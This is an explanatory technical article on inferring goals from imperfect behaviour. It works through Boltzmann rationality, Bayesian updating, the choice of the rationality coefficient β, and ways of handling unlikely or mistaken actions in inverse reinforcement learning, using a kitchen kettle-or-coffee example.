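# How goal inference handles unlikely human actions and unexpected behaviour

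## How does a machine infer a goal from imperfect behaviour?

Goal inference means using an agent's observed actions to work out what it is trying to achieve. A household robot might use it to tell which appliance someone is walking towards, and a navigation system might use it to guess a driver's destination from the first few turns and warn of trouble on the road ahead. Stuart Russell and others have also proposed that AI systems could learn human values this way, according to an AI Alignment Forum essay by Steinhardt and Evans, because no one can observe values directly and records of behaviour are plentiful.

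Computer scientists usually call this problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions by how much the agent wants them, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. IRL starts with observed behaviour and looks for the reward function that best explains it. Cognitive scientists who study how people read each other's intentions call much the same idea inverse planning. In both fields, the observer needs a model of how goals lead to actions, and uses it to reason backwards from the actions to the goal. People take wrong turns and forget things, so a model that doesn't allow for mistakes will soon fail to explain their behaviour.

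### Q-values and Bayes' rule

A person walks into a kitchen and wants to reach either the kettle or the coffee machine. The person can go left, right or back. The state s is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, which here is the positions of the person and the appliances. An action a is one of the three moves. A transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state s′, given the current state and action.

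Rewards alone do not rank the moves, because a step towards the kettle may earn nothing until the step after it. The Q-value fills this gap. It is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts well afterwards:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

R(s) is the reward in the current state, the sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the most reward the agent can expect from s′ onwards. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. In the kitchen, the Q-values depend on what the person wants:

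| Goal | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Coffee machine | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The best move in each row scores 0, and the other scores are what the person loses by taking a detour. The kettle is to the left and the coffee machine is to the right. Going back is the worst move for either goal, though it is slightly less bad for someone who wants coffee.

The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each goal before seeing anything. Let the kettle and the coffee machine have even odds, 0.5 each. Together they make up the hypothesis space, the set of goals that the observer considers possible. When the person moves, Bayes' rule turns the prior into an updated belief, the posterior:

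P(goal | s,a) = P(a | s,goal) × P(goal) / Σ P(a | s,goal′) × P(goal′)

The sum in the denominator runs over every goal in the hypothesis space and makes the posteriors add up to 1. The observed move affects the posterior only through the likelihood, P(a | s,goal), which is how probable the move would be if the person had that goal. After several moves, the observer multiplies the likelihoods together, which is valid if each choice depends only on the goal and the current state. The observer still needs a way to obtain these likelihoods.

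### The trouble with a perfect agent

IRL began with the simplest assumption, that people always take the action with the highest Q-value. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looked for reward functions under which no other action would have done better than the observed one in any state. Many reward functions meet this condition. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every action equally good, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that made the observed action much better than the alternatives while keeping the rewards small. They did not discuss how the human had arrived at the behaviour, so they assumed optimality without arguing for it, as Cundy and Filan (2018) point out in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They did list suboptimal behaviour among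 the problems for later work.

In the kitchen, perfect rationality gives "left" probability 1 under the kettle and 0 under the coffee machine, so a single step identifies the goal. Suppose the observer watches the same person, who always wants the kettle, on five mornings. The person goes left on the first four and then, half asleep, goes right on the fifth. "Right" has probability 0 under the kettle, so the posterior for the kettle drops to 0 and can never recover, because every later update multiplies that zero by another number. The first morning had already ruled out the coffee machine, so no possible goal remains and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero.

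Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, explain that if a person is assumed to be perfectly rational, each choice acts as a hard constraint. It permanently rules out any reward function under which an alternative would have scored higher. Real people make mistakes, so enough observations will probably rule out the true reward function too. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that even when the person makes no mistake, a planner that captures only part of the relevant situation will fail to find a reward function that makes the behaviour optimal. For example, if a bag of shopping on the kitchen floor is missing from the observer's map, a person who walks around it will seem to take an inefficient route.

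### The Boltzmann model

The usual repair is to assume that better actions are more likely and worse ones less likely, but that none is impossible. The Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, makes the probability of each action proportional to the exponential of its Q-value:

P(a | s,goal) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′. The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the model approaches the perfect agent. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls this formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning.

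With β = 1 and the kettle as the goal, the three exponentials are exp(0) = 1, exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−4) = 0.018. They add up to 1.154, so "left" has probability 1/1.154, or 0.867. The same sum for the coffee machine gives "left" a probability of 0.135/1.185, or 0.114. The full set is:

| Goal | Left | Right | Back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Coffee machine | 0.114 | 0.844 | 0.042 |

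When the person goes left, the posterior for the kettle is 0.867 / (0.867 + 0.114), so the observer's belief in the kettle rises from 50% to 88%. Each step left multiplies the odds in favour of the kettle by about 7.6, and a step right multiplies them by about 0.14. The observer can now recover from a wrong step on a half-asleep morning, and after four lefts and a right still puts the probability of the kettle at 99.8%.

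How much the observer learns from a move depends heavily on β. At β = 0.5, the first step left would raise belief in the kettle to only 74%, while at β = 3 it would raise it to 99.8%. An observer who overestimates the person's precision therefore becomes confident too fast. A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling every Q-value and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so, as Pitis notes, an observer can infer only the product of β and the reward scale from choices alone. Adding the same constant to every Q-value also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator, so only the differences between the actions' Q-values matter.

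### Where the exponential comes from

The formula is older than IRL. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the relative odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on which other options are available, a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows that each option has a fixed desirability and that people choose options in proportion to it. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on models of human behaviour for robotics, describes the remaining steps. Making desirability an exponential function of reward gives the Luce–Shepard choice rule, which is then applied to whole sequences of actions.

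Pitis gives a short argument for using an exponential rather than some other function that rises with reward. Suppose the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their Q-values, so that a gap of x gives odds of f(x). For a person who wants the kettle, the gap between left and right is 2 and the gap between right and back is also 2, so the gap between left and back is 4. The odds of left against back must equal the odds of left against right times the odds of right against back, so f(4) = f(2) × f(2). The same must hold for gaps of any size, and exponentials are the only increasing functions that turn sums into products in this way. In the kitchen example, left is 7.4 times as likely as right and right is 7.4 times as likely as back, so left is about 55 times as likely as back.

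*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) brought the formula to the study of how people understand one another. It combined the formula with Bayes' rule to predict what human observers would conclude about a moving figure's goal. Ramachandran and Amir had already proposed much the same combination for machine learning in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They treated a person's actions as evidence about the reward function and interpreted the coefficient (α in their notation) as the degree of confidence in that person's ability to choose well, so they did not have to assume an infallible expert. Their method also gave a probability for every candidate reward function, whereas Ng and Russell's returned only one function. In tests on simulated agents that were competent but not optimal, such as a learner stopped before it had fully mastered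 its task, the method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

Ziebart and colleagues derived an exponential rule differently, and theirs applies to whole routes instead of single actions. A route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If three routes are equally good and two of them share their first stretch, this model gives each route a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities action by action splits them evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. In the kitchen example, the two models agree as long as each move opens up only one route.

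### Two reasons to believe it

Ziebart and colleagues' justification rests on the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and under this principle a modeller who knows only a few facts chooses the most even distribution consistent with them. Jeon and colleagues apply this to a person who "satisfices", Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Suppose the observer knows only that the person falls short of the best available reward by some average amount ε. Many patterns of error produce the same average. For example, the person might sometimes drift right but never go back, or sometimes go back but never drift right. The observer has no basis for choosing between these patterns, so they take the distribution with the highest entropy. Finding it with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising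 under a constraint, gives log P(a) = βQ(a) + constant, which is the Boltzmann formula with β as the multiplier. Each average shortfall matches exactly one β. For the person who wants the kettle, β = 1 corresponds to an average shortfall of 0.30, compared with 2.00 for someone who moves at random.

A different argument starts from the cost of thinking. Ortega and Braun, in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012), model a decision-maker for whom deliberation uses up resources. In Cundy and Filan's summary, the person begins indifferent between the actions and can spend a limited amount of energy on finding out which are good. The best such a person can do is to maximise expected reward minus a charge for moving away from indifference:

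Σ P(a)Q(a) − (1/β) × D

Here D is the relative entropy, which measures how far the final choice probabilities are from the equal ones at the start. The solution is again the Boltzmann formula. When deliberation takes little effort, β is high. In the kettle example with β = 1, shifting from three equal chances to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 takes 0.95 bits of information, while going left with certainty would take 1.58 bits.

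The two arguments should not count as independent confirmations. When the starting point is indifference, D is a constant minus the entropy, so both arguments solve the same problem with the objective and the constraint swapped. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) states explicitly that maximising expected utility with a floor on entropy is the dual of maximising entropy at a given expected utility. The maximum entropy argument concerns what an observer may assume when it knows little about a person's mistakes, so it would hold even if people didn't decide the way the deliberation argument supposes. But the deliberation argument is a hypothesis about the person. It suggests, for instance, that someone in a hurry should show a lower β, and an experiment could prove that wrong.

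### How well it fits people

Baker and colleagues tested whether human observers reason as the model does. Sixteen participants watched a dot, introduced as a member of an alien species, move through simple mazes containing three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was at various points along the way. A Boltzmann model with one fixed goal correlated with their ratings at 0.82, and a version that allowed the goal to change reached 0.97. However, a crude rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96, and the experimenters had to single out trials where that move was ambiguous to separate the rule clearly from the changing-goal model. The fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2, because the fixed-goal model could account for detours only as noise. A low β can therefore reflect explanations the observer has not considered as much as carelessness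 in the person.

These ratings show how people interpret behaviour, not how they behave. To study behaviour itself, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They learned the drivers' preferences from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the rest. On average, the path-based model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance driven, compared with 77% for the action-by-action model and 72% for picking the fastest route. Exponential preference seems to describe taxi driving reasonably well, but the fastest-route model, which makes no allowance for error, was nearly as accurate.

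The formula's best-known weakness comes from the independence condition used to derive it. Suppose a designer splits "back" into two moves, back past the fridge and back past the sink, each with the same Q-value as before. For someone who wants the kettle, the total probability of going back nearly doubles, from 0.016 to 0.031, even though nothing about the person has changed. *LESS is More* calls this the duplicates problem. It matters most for rare actions, whose probabilities then depend on how finely the designer describes them. The formula also makes the probability of a mistake depend only on how much value it loses, whereas many human errors follow habits and biases. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues on similar grounds that inferring what people value will require richer models of bounded rationality.

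In the kitchen, these weaknesses hardly matter when the person steps left or right, because the step is much more likely under one goal than the other. But going back is unlikely under either goal, with a probability of 0.016 if the person wants the kettle and 0.042 if the person wants coffee. If the person goes back anyway, what should the observer conclude?

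## What does one very unlikely action do to the inferred goal?

By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees the person go back should conclude that the person probably wants coffee. At β = 1, going back is about 2.6 times as likely if the goal is the coffee machine as if it is the kettle, so belief in the coffee machine rises from 50% to 73%. If the observer assumes a more careful person, with β = 3, the probability of going back falls from 0.016 to about 0.000006 for the kettle and from 0.042 to about 0.00012 for the coffee machine. The observer would then expect to see someone go back only once in about 15,000 visits, but seeing it would raise belief in the coffee machine from 50% to 95%.

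Going back is a poorly explained action, meaning it has a low probability under every goal in the hypothesis space. A human onlooker might guess that the person had left their glasses in the hall. The observer cannot infer this, because it has to divide all its probability between the kettle and the coffee machine.

### Only the ratio matters

For two goals, Bayes' rule has a simple form in terms of odds:

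P(coffee | back) / P(kettle | back) = [P(back | coffee) / P(back | kettle)] × [P(coffee) / P(kettle)]

The observed move affects the inference only through the first bracket, the likelihood ratio. The move's overall probability, the denominator in the original version of the rule, was the only quantity that measured how strange the move was, and it has cancelled out. Suppose a wet floor made going back a further 10 points worse for either goal. At β = 1, the probability of going back would fall to about one in 1.4 million if the goal were the kettle and one in 500,000 if it were the coffee machine. The observer would still end up 73% sure that the goal was the coffee machine.

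This reasoning is sound if the person must want one or the other. The action is improbable under both goals, but less so if the person wants the coffee machine. But the calculation gives the same answer under misspecification, when the observer's model doesn't match the person, for example because a goal is missing. The observer therefore can't tell the two situations apart from the posterior.

### How β sets the size of the swing

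Taking natural logarithms of the likelihood ratio, and substituting the Boltzmann formula, gives the shift in the log-odds:

shift towards coffee = β × [Q(back) for coffee − Q(back) for kettle] + log(Z for kettle / Z for coffee)

The Q-values are −3 and −4, so the first term is β. The second term is a correction, where each Z is the sum of exponentials in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. There are three moves and the best one scores 0 under either goal, so each Z lies between 1 and 3. The correction can never exceed log 3, about 1.1, in either direction. It is −0.03 at β = 1 and almost zero at β = 3. The first term has no such limit, so the shift grows roughly as β times the difference in how bad the action is under each goal.

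| β | Back, if kettle | Back, if coffee | Shift in log-odds | Belief in coffee machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.140 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.000006 | 0.00012 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000003 | 5.00 | 99.3% |

As β rises, the move becomes less believable under both goals while the observer becomes more certain which goal produced it.

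Under the same formula, an ordinary step left shifts the log-odds about twice as much as the move back, because the Q-values for "left" differ by 2 between the goals and those for "back" differ by only 1. That 1-point difference is between two very bad scores, which a designer has little reason to get exactly right and will rarely have data to check. If the designer had given "back" a score of −5 for the coffee machine instead of −3, the move back at β = 3 would have left the observer 95% sure of the kettle.

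Earlier evidence can partly offset an unlikely action. If the person goes back after taking four steps to the left, belief in the kettle is still 99.9% at β = 1. Later evidence also helps. If the person goes back on the first morning and left on the second, belief in the kettle recovers to 74%. A poorly explained action does the most harm when it comes first and the observer has to act on it immediately.

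### Overestimating the person

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved a general result about mistakes. Suppose the person makes a choice c, and under their true reward function r it falls short of the best available choice c* by an amount Δ. In the Boltzmann formula, every term of the sum in the denominator is positive and one of them is exp(βr(c*)), so the sum is at least that large. It follows that

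P(c | r) ≤ exp(βr(c)) / exp(βr(c*)) = exp(−βΔ)

The likelihood of the true reward therefore falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a person who wants the kettle, going back has a Δ of 4, so the bound is 0.018 at β = 1 and 0.000006 at β = 3.

An unlikely action misleads the observer only if it is more likely under some wrong goal than under the true one, as a step right is in the kitchen. If the action is equally unlikely under every goal, the posterior doesn't change. Suppose the person wants the kettle and has β = 1, but the observer assumes β = 3. The person's first step is to the right about once in nine visits, and each time the observer becomes 99.8% sure that the goal is the coffee machine. With β = 3, someone who wants the kettle would make that mistake only about once in 400 visits.

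Ghosal and colleagues also explain that the observer becomes more confident as β increases because its belief concentrates on the reward functions under which the person's choice was best. When no candidate reward function makes the choice best, as with going back, belief concentrates on the one under which the choice falls least short of the best option.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal β

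An observer can't rely on choices alone to avoid overestimating β, because choices reveal only the product of β and the reward scale. Someone with β = 3 and the kitchen's Q-values makes the same choices as someone with β = 1 whose losses are all three times as large, so that going back loses 12 points instead of 4 when the goal is the kettle. Watching more visits won't show whether a person is careful about mild preferences or careless about strong ones. Pitis adds that none of the sets of axioms leading to the Boltzmann formula determines β. Designers therefore waste effort when they tune β and the reward scale separately.

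The kitchen example avoids this problem because its table fixes the Q-values in advance. Elsewhere the designer has to fix either β or the scale of the reward, or learn one of them from a separate source. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) takes the last approach for a planner who gathers preferences from several people and needs their rewards on a common scale. The planner estimates each person's β and divides that person's fitted reward by it. The resulting error bound divides the error in β by the estimated β, so an error of a given size matters most when the person chooses almost at random.

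### Setting β in practice

Many designers assume a value for β. According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns a probability distribution over reward functions. In its main experiments, the learner used the same β that had generated the demonstrations, which avoided the difficulty of choosing one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) infers a reward function from people's choices between pairs of a model's outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes a more flexible assumption, varying β from one comparison to the next and lowering it where cognitive biases are likely to distort the answer.

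Calibration measures β instead of assuming a value for it. The experimenter tells a person which reward to pursue, watches what they do, and finds the β that makes their behaviour most probable. In the kitchen example, the experimenter could ask someone to fetch the kettle 100 times. If they go left 87 times, right 11 times and back twice, they lose an average of 0.30 points per visit, which is the average loss expected at β = 1.

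Ghosal and colleagues tested whether calibration is worth the trouble. Their simulated people gave feedback about routes across a 10-by-10 grid with squares of four colours, and the learner had to work out how much reward each colour carried. It considered 1,000 candidate reward functions, all with the same overall size, which settled the question of scale. It received five pieces of feedback of one type:

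- demonstrations, in which the person walks a route;
- comparisons, in which the person picks the better of two routes;
- emergency stops, in which the person decides when to halt a moving robot.

To calibrate β, the learner also saw five responses for each of four known reward functions, which let it estimate β with an average error of 0.05 to 0.06. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the calibrated learner clearly outperformed one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value. When they were more careful, assuming β = 1 did little harm to the learner's later behaviour, although its estimates of the reward values were less accurate. Calibration also helped with some systematic biases, but not with excessive optimism.

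β also affects which question a learner should ask. When people were equally rational in both tasks, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons were more informative at low β. A careless person giving a demonstration can choose among many routes that reveal little about their preferences, while a well-designed comparison offers only two options, both revealing. In one test, the simulated people were poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and excellent at comparisons (β = 10), and a learner that assumed β = 1 throughout performed poorly mainly because it asked the wrong questions. In another, the learner assumed β = 10 when the true values ranged from 0.1 to 1, and it performed poorly mainly because it read too much into the answers.

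A study with seven volunteers gave similar results. They steered a dot across the grid at six steps a second, and it kept sliding in its last direction whenever they failed to press a key. They also compared pairs of routes with no time limit. For each of five reward functions, Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β on the other four, then tested the learner on that one. Calibration improved learning from the difficult demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people already chose almost perfectly. The gain was most significant when the learner selected its own questions (p = 0.0001). All 35 trials came from the same seven people, so evidence from outside simulation is limited. The method also requires people to pursue an assigned reward, which may be hard to arrange outside a laboratory.

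Without a known task, the observer can estimate β and the reward together. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, treat rationality as expertise, meaning how reliably someone chooses the actions that best serve their own objective. They made the weights in each candidate set of preferences add up to 1, which fixed the scale so that the level of expertise was meaningful. Simulated people drove a robot across five maps containing preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The learner used 20 trips to update its belief over every pairing of a candidate set of preferences with one of six levels of expertise.

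For comparison, another learner assumed a single level of expertise from the wrong group, such as treating a novice as an expert. Its inferred preferences led to about 100 times as much regret (the value lost by acting on the wrong preferences) as joint estimation. This is close to a worst case, because the assumed rationality was wrong by a factor of at least five and sometimes a thousand. Joint estimation also did better when the simulated people were experts, whom the other learner could only underrate, so guessing too low can also do harm. Expertise was easier to learn than preferences. Five trips were usually enough to place someone in the right broad group, while a good estimate of their preferences took about 15.

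Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used these estimates to describe the person. An observer can also keep updating β as it watches and treat a drop in β as a sign that its own model fits badly.

### When it helps to guess low

A designer who can neither calibrate β nor collect enough data to estimate it has to choose between guessing too low and guessing too high. If the guess is too low, the observer needs more data than necessary to infer the goal. Suppose a person who wants the kettle has β = 3 and almost never takes a wrong step. An observer who knows this is 99.8% sure of the kettle after one step to the left, whereas an observer who assumes β = 0.5 needs five steps to pass 99%. Overestimating β leads to confident mistakes, which are usually worse for a robot that acts on its first inference.

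Ghosal and colleagues recommend assuming a β that is too low rather than too high. They argue partly that if the person is perfectly rational, the true reward function fits their choices as well as any other, whatever β the observer assumes. The proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which differs between reward functions, so the claim does not hold in general. For example, a goal that deducted 10 points for every move except "left" would explain a step left better than the kettle goal does. The recommendation therefore rests mainly on their simulations.

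In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested more directly how the assumed value of β, which measures the expert's rationality, affects what a learner infers. They chose four values that produced behaviour in a grid world ranging from random wandering to near-perfect play, and trained a learner with each assumed value on demonstrations from each kind of expert. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They scored each learner by the gap between the probabilities that it and the expert gave to the best action in situations outside the training data. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when the assumed β was lower than the expert's. With more demonstrations, the assumed β mattered more, and a value close to the true one explained the behaviour better. Overall, a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. The test measured how well the learner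 reproduced the expert's choices, so it does not show directly that the learner recovered a better reward function.

With unlimited data, a wrong β can be harmless. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learner that knows the person's exact choice probabilities and may pick any reward function still ranks all possible ways of behaving correctly when its β is wrong, because it scales the reward up or down to compensate. This tolerance is specific to β. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that a wide class of models is not robust to any error in the discount factor γ. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a model that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no misspecification.

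The kitchen observer cannot rescale its fixed Q-values, but it will still settle on the right goal. If the person wants the kettle and their true β is 1, each step moves the log-odds towards the kettle by 1.5 on average when the observer assumes β = 1, and by 4.4 when it assumes β = 3. The observer that assumes β = 3 will be overconfident before it settles, sometimes about the wrong appliance.

More data does not always remove the loss caused by assuming the wrong β. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that chooses the settings, such as different mazes, in which an expert demonstrates a task, and then has to perform the task in other settings. If the learner assumes the wrong β, it recovers the true reward multiplied by the ratio of the true β to the assumed one. For moderate errors, the loss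 from this is at most a constant times (true β / assumed β − 1)², so the bound is four times as large for a 20% error as for a 10% error. Further demonstrations cannot reduce this part of the loss, because they only make the learner more certain of the rescaled reward.

This is compatible with the finding that a wrong β is harmless, because the two analyses judge the learner differently. Villin and colleagues score how randomly the learner behaves, so a learner with a shrunken reward acts too randomly and scores worse. If the learner used the same reward only to pick the best action, the rescaling would make no difference. The rescaling does matter to an observer that has to predict how often a person will take a wrong step, because that frequency depends on β and the reward scale together.

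## Can the observer throw away actions that look like mistakes?

When the person in the kitchen goes back, an observer at β = 1 becomes 73% sure that the goal is the coffee machine, because of a small gap between two very bad scores. The observer could leave the move out, which can mean three different things. It can delete the move from its data, so the posterior stays where it was. It can keep the move but use a model that gives anything that bad a probability of exactly zero, and then Bayes' rule may have no answer. Or it can exclude some of the moves the person did not make, on the grounds that the person could not have made them. That changes the denominator of the Boltzmann formula and can shift the inferred goal in either direction. Leaving unlikely future actions out of a prediction carries different risks.

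### Deleting an action

Deleting a move is the same as setting β to 0 for that move alone. The move is then equally likely under every goal, so belief in the coffee machine stays at 50%. A simple filter deletes any move whose probability is below some cut-off under every goal. At β = 1, a cut-off of 0.05 removes "back" (0.016 for the kettle and 0.042 for the coffee machine) and keeps the other two moves.

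The observer has to delete the move for every goal. Suppose it applied a cut-off of 0.03 to each goal separately. It would ignore the move when scoring the kettle but multiply the coffee machine's score by 0.042. Belief in the kettle would rise to 96%, because the goal that explained the move worst would receive no penalty for it.

Filtering also misses many real mistakes. If someone who wants the kettle steps right while half asleep, the filter keeps the move because it would have a probability of 0.844 if the goal were the coffee machine. The filter detects actions that the possible goals explain poorly, and these need not be mistakes.

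A mixture model discounts odd actions by degrees. It assumes that each action is goal-directed with probability 1 − η, and otherwise is noise, equally likely to be any of the |A| available actions:

P(a | s,goal) = (1 − η) × Boltzmann probability + η/|A|

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a similar model, in which an agent usually carries out the action it intended but occasionally carries out a different one at random. After seeing an action, the observer can work out how likely it is to have been noise:

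P(noise | s,a) = (η/|A|) / Σ P(goal) × P(a | s,goal)

The sum runs over the goals and uses the mixture probabilities from the first formula. With η = 0.05 and β = 1, a move back has a 38% chance of being noise, and belief in the coffee machine rises to 64%, compared with 73% under the plain Boltzmann model. At β = 3, the chance of noise is 99.6%, and belief rises to only 50.2% instead of 95%. Ordinary moves lose little of their weight as evidence. A step left at β = 3 still makes the observer 98% sure of the kettle. The mixture also limits how much any one move can matter. With three available moves and η = 0.05, a single move can change the odds by a factor of at most 58, however high β is.

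The observer can also estimate the noise from the data. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives each observed action its own rationality coefficient between 0 and 1. The prior favours values near 1 but allows a few near 0, which suits data where most behaviour is good and a little is very bad. The algorithm alternates between estimating each action's coefficient given the current guess at the reward function and re-estimating the reward function given the coefficients. An action with a coefficient near 0 has almost no influence on the estimated reward function.

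In grid worlds where a tenth of the simulated trajectories were much noisier than the rest, this method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ramachandran and Amir's, which treats every action as equally reliable. Zheng and colleagues also applied it to more than 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen. In a tenth of the training trips, the taxi had no passenger or made an obvious detour. The method predicted ordinary trips with passengers better than the two alternatives they tried.

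The drivers of the empty taxis may not have been making mistakes, though, because they were looking for passengers, a goal the model did not include. Ignoring these drivers made sense for learning how drivers reach a destination, but an observer trying to learn what taxi drivers want would have thrown away the evidence for a second goal.

### What the deleted actions could have shown

The same thing can happen in the kitchen if the person goes back on five mornings in a row because their glasses are in the hall. An observer with β = 3 and η = 0.05 attributes each move to noise, and its beliefs about the kettle and the coffee machine hardly change. Yet under its own model, the probability of five such mornings in a row is about one in 760 million. Because the observer dismisses the moves one at a time, it misses the pattern that would have shown that its model lacked a goal.

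Deleting unlikely actions can also keep the observer wrong when the true goal is in its hypothesis space. If someone who wants the kettle steps right by mistake, an observer with β = 3, as before, becomes 99.8% sure that they want the coffee machine. If it then deletes every move with a probability below 1% under the goal it considers most likely, it will delete every later step left, because someone who wants the coffee machine steps left only 0.25% of the time. It will stay 99.8% sure of the coffee machine. Without the filter, one step left would bring it back to even odds, and a second would make it 99.8% sure of the kettle. Zheng and colleagues' algorithm also judges actions against its current guess at the reward, so it relies on their assumption that bad behaviour is rare.

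Sometimes the bad behaviour is informative in itself. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, cite Zheng and colleagues' method as an example of treating failed demonstrations as noise, and propose learning from them instead. Their learner receives one set of demonstrations labelled as successes and another labelled as failures. It starts from a standard method that looks for the most random behaviour whose average features match those of the successes, where a feature might be how often the robot is in the same place as an obstacle. Shiarlis and colleagues add a term to the objective that favours behaviour unlike the failures. Each feature's weight in the reward function is then the sum of a part learned from the successes and a part learned from the failures. The failure part is:

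weight = (feature's average in the learner's behaviour − its average in the failures) / λ

If the failed runs hit the obstacle more often than the learner does, the weight is negative and collisions lower the learner's reward. A large λ gives the failures little influence, so the algorithm can keep learning stable by starting with a large value and lowering it gradually. A failed run may be wrong in only one respect. If it reaches the target but hits the obstacle on the way, the learner can still copy the successful runs in reaching the target.

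Shiarlis and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Their method, which learned from both successful and failed runs, earned more of the true reward than the standard method, which used only the successful ones. This held even when the failed runs also reached the target. When the successful runs showed only how to reach the target and the failed runs showed only how to collide, the learner combined the two and avoided the obstacle better than the successful runs did. In a separate test, the advantage remained when the successful runs covered 2,000 starting positions and the failed runs covered only five.

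They also had 47 recordings of an expert driving a telepresence robot politely around people, and 59 bad runs made by deliberately breaking social norms in a simulator. They fitted a reward function to each set and used these to generate new demonstrations, so they would know the correct answer. The method again beat the standard one. But the experimenters had designed all these failures to show what not to do, and the failures came with labels, whereas a person who goes back in the kitchen doesn't say whether the move was a failure.

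Other methods keep unlabelled mistakes and try to interpret them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) describes a method that estimates how far each demonstrator's idea of the reward is from the true one and how precisely they act on it. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, point out that filters and weights only let a learner imitate an action or ignore it, although the person may have meant to do something slightly different. Their robot considers every action within a radius Δ of the one it observed. It then learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is confident in each situation and stays within those radii. If someone teaching a robot air hockey narrowly misses the puck, the robot can learn the hit that the person probably intended.

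In tests with simulated noise and with demonstrations from 20 people, this approach generally learned better policies than methods that copied or down-weighted the flawed actions. If Δ is too large, the robot can settle on a simple policy that has little to do with the demonstrations, which is also the danger of deleting actions. The method also needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for joystick movements but not in the kitchen, where no other move is "close to" going back.

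### Giving bad actions zero probability

The Boltzmann model gives every action some probability, however bad it is. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, change this by measuring randomness differently. Where the Boltzmann formula comes from the usual Shannon entropy, they use a form of Tsallis entropy, ½(1 − Σ P(a)²). For a single decision, the probabilities are those that maximise

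Σ P(a)Q(a) + α × ½(1 − Σ P(a)²)

The number α sets how much randomness is worth, which is the job of 1/β in the Boltzmann model. Increasing P(a) slightly changes this total at a rate of Q(a) − αP(a). At the maximum, the rate must be the same for every action that has a positive probability, since otherwise moving some probability from one to another would raise the total. If the shared rate is ατ, then P(a) = Q(a)/α − τ. For a bad enough action this would be negative, so its probability is zero instead:

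P(a) = max(Q(a)/α − τ, 0)

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, τ equals (Σ Q(a)/α − 1)/K, where K is the number of actions with positive probability and the sum is over those actions. The result is called a sparsemax policy. The Boltzmann model never gives an action zero probability because Shannon entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero, so the entropy gained by giving even the worst action a tiny probability outweighs the loss in expected value. Tsallis entropy rises at a finite rate, so a large enough loss outweighs the gain and the action gets zero probability.

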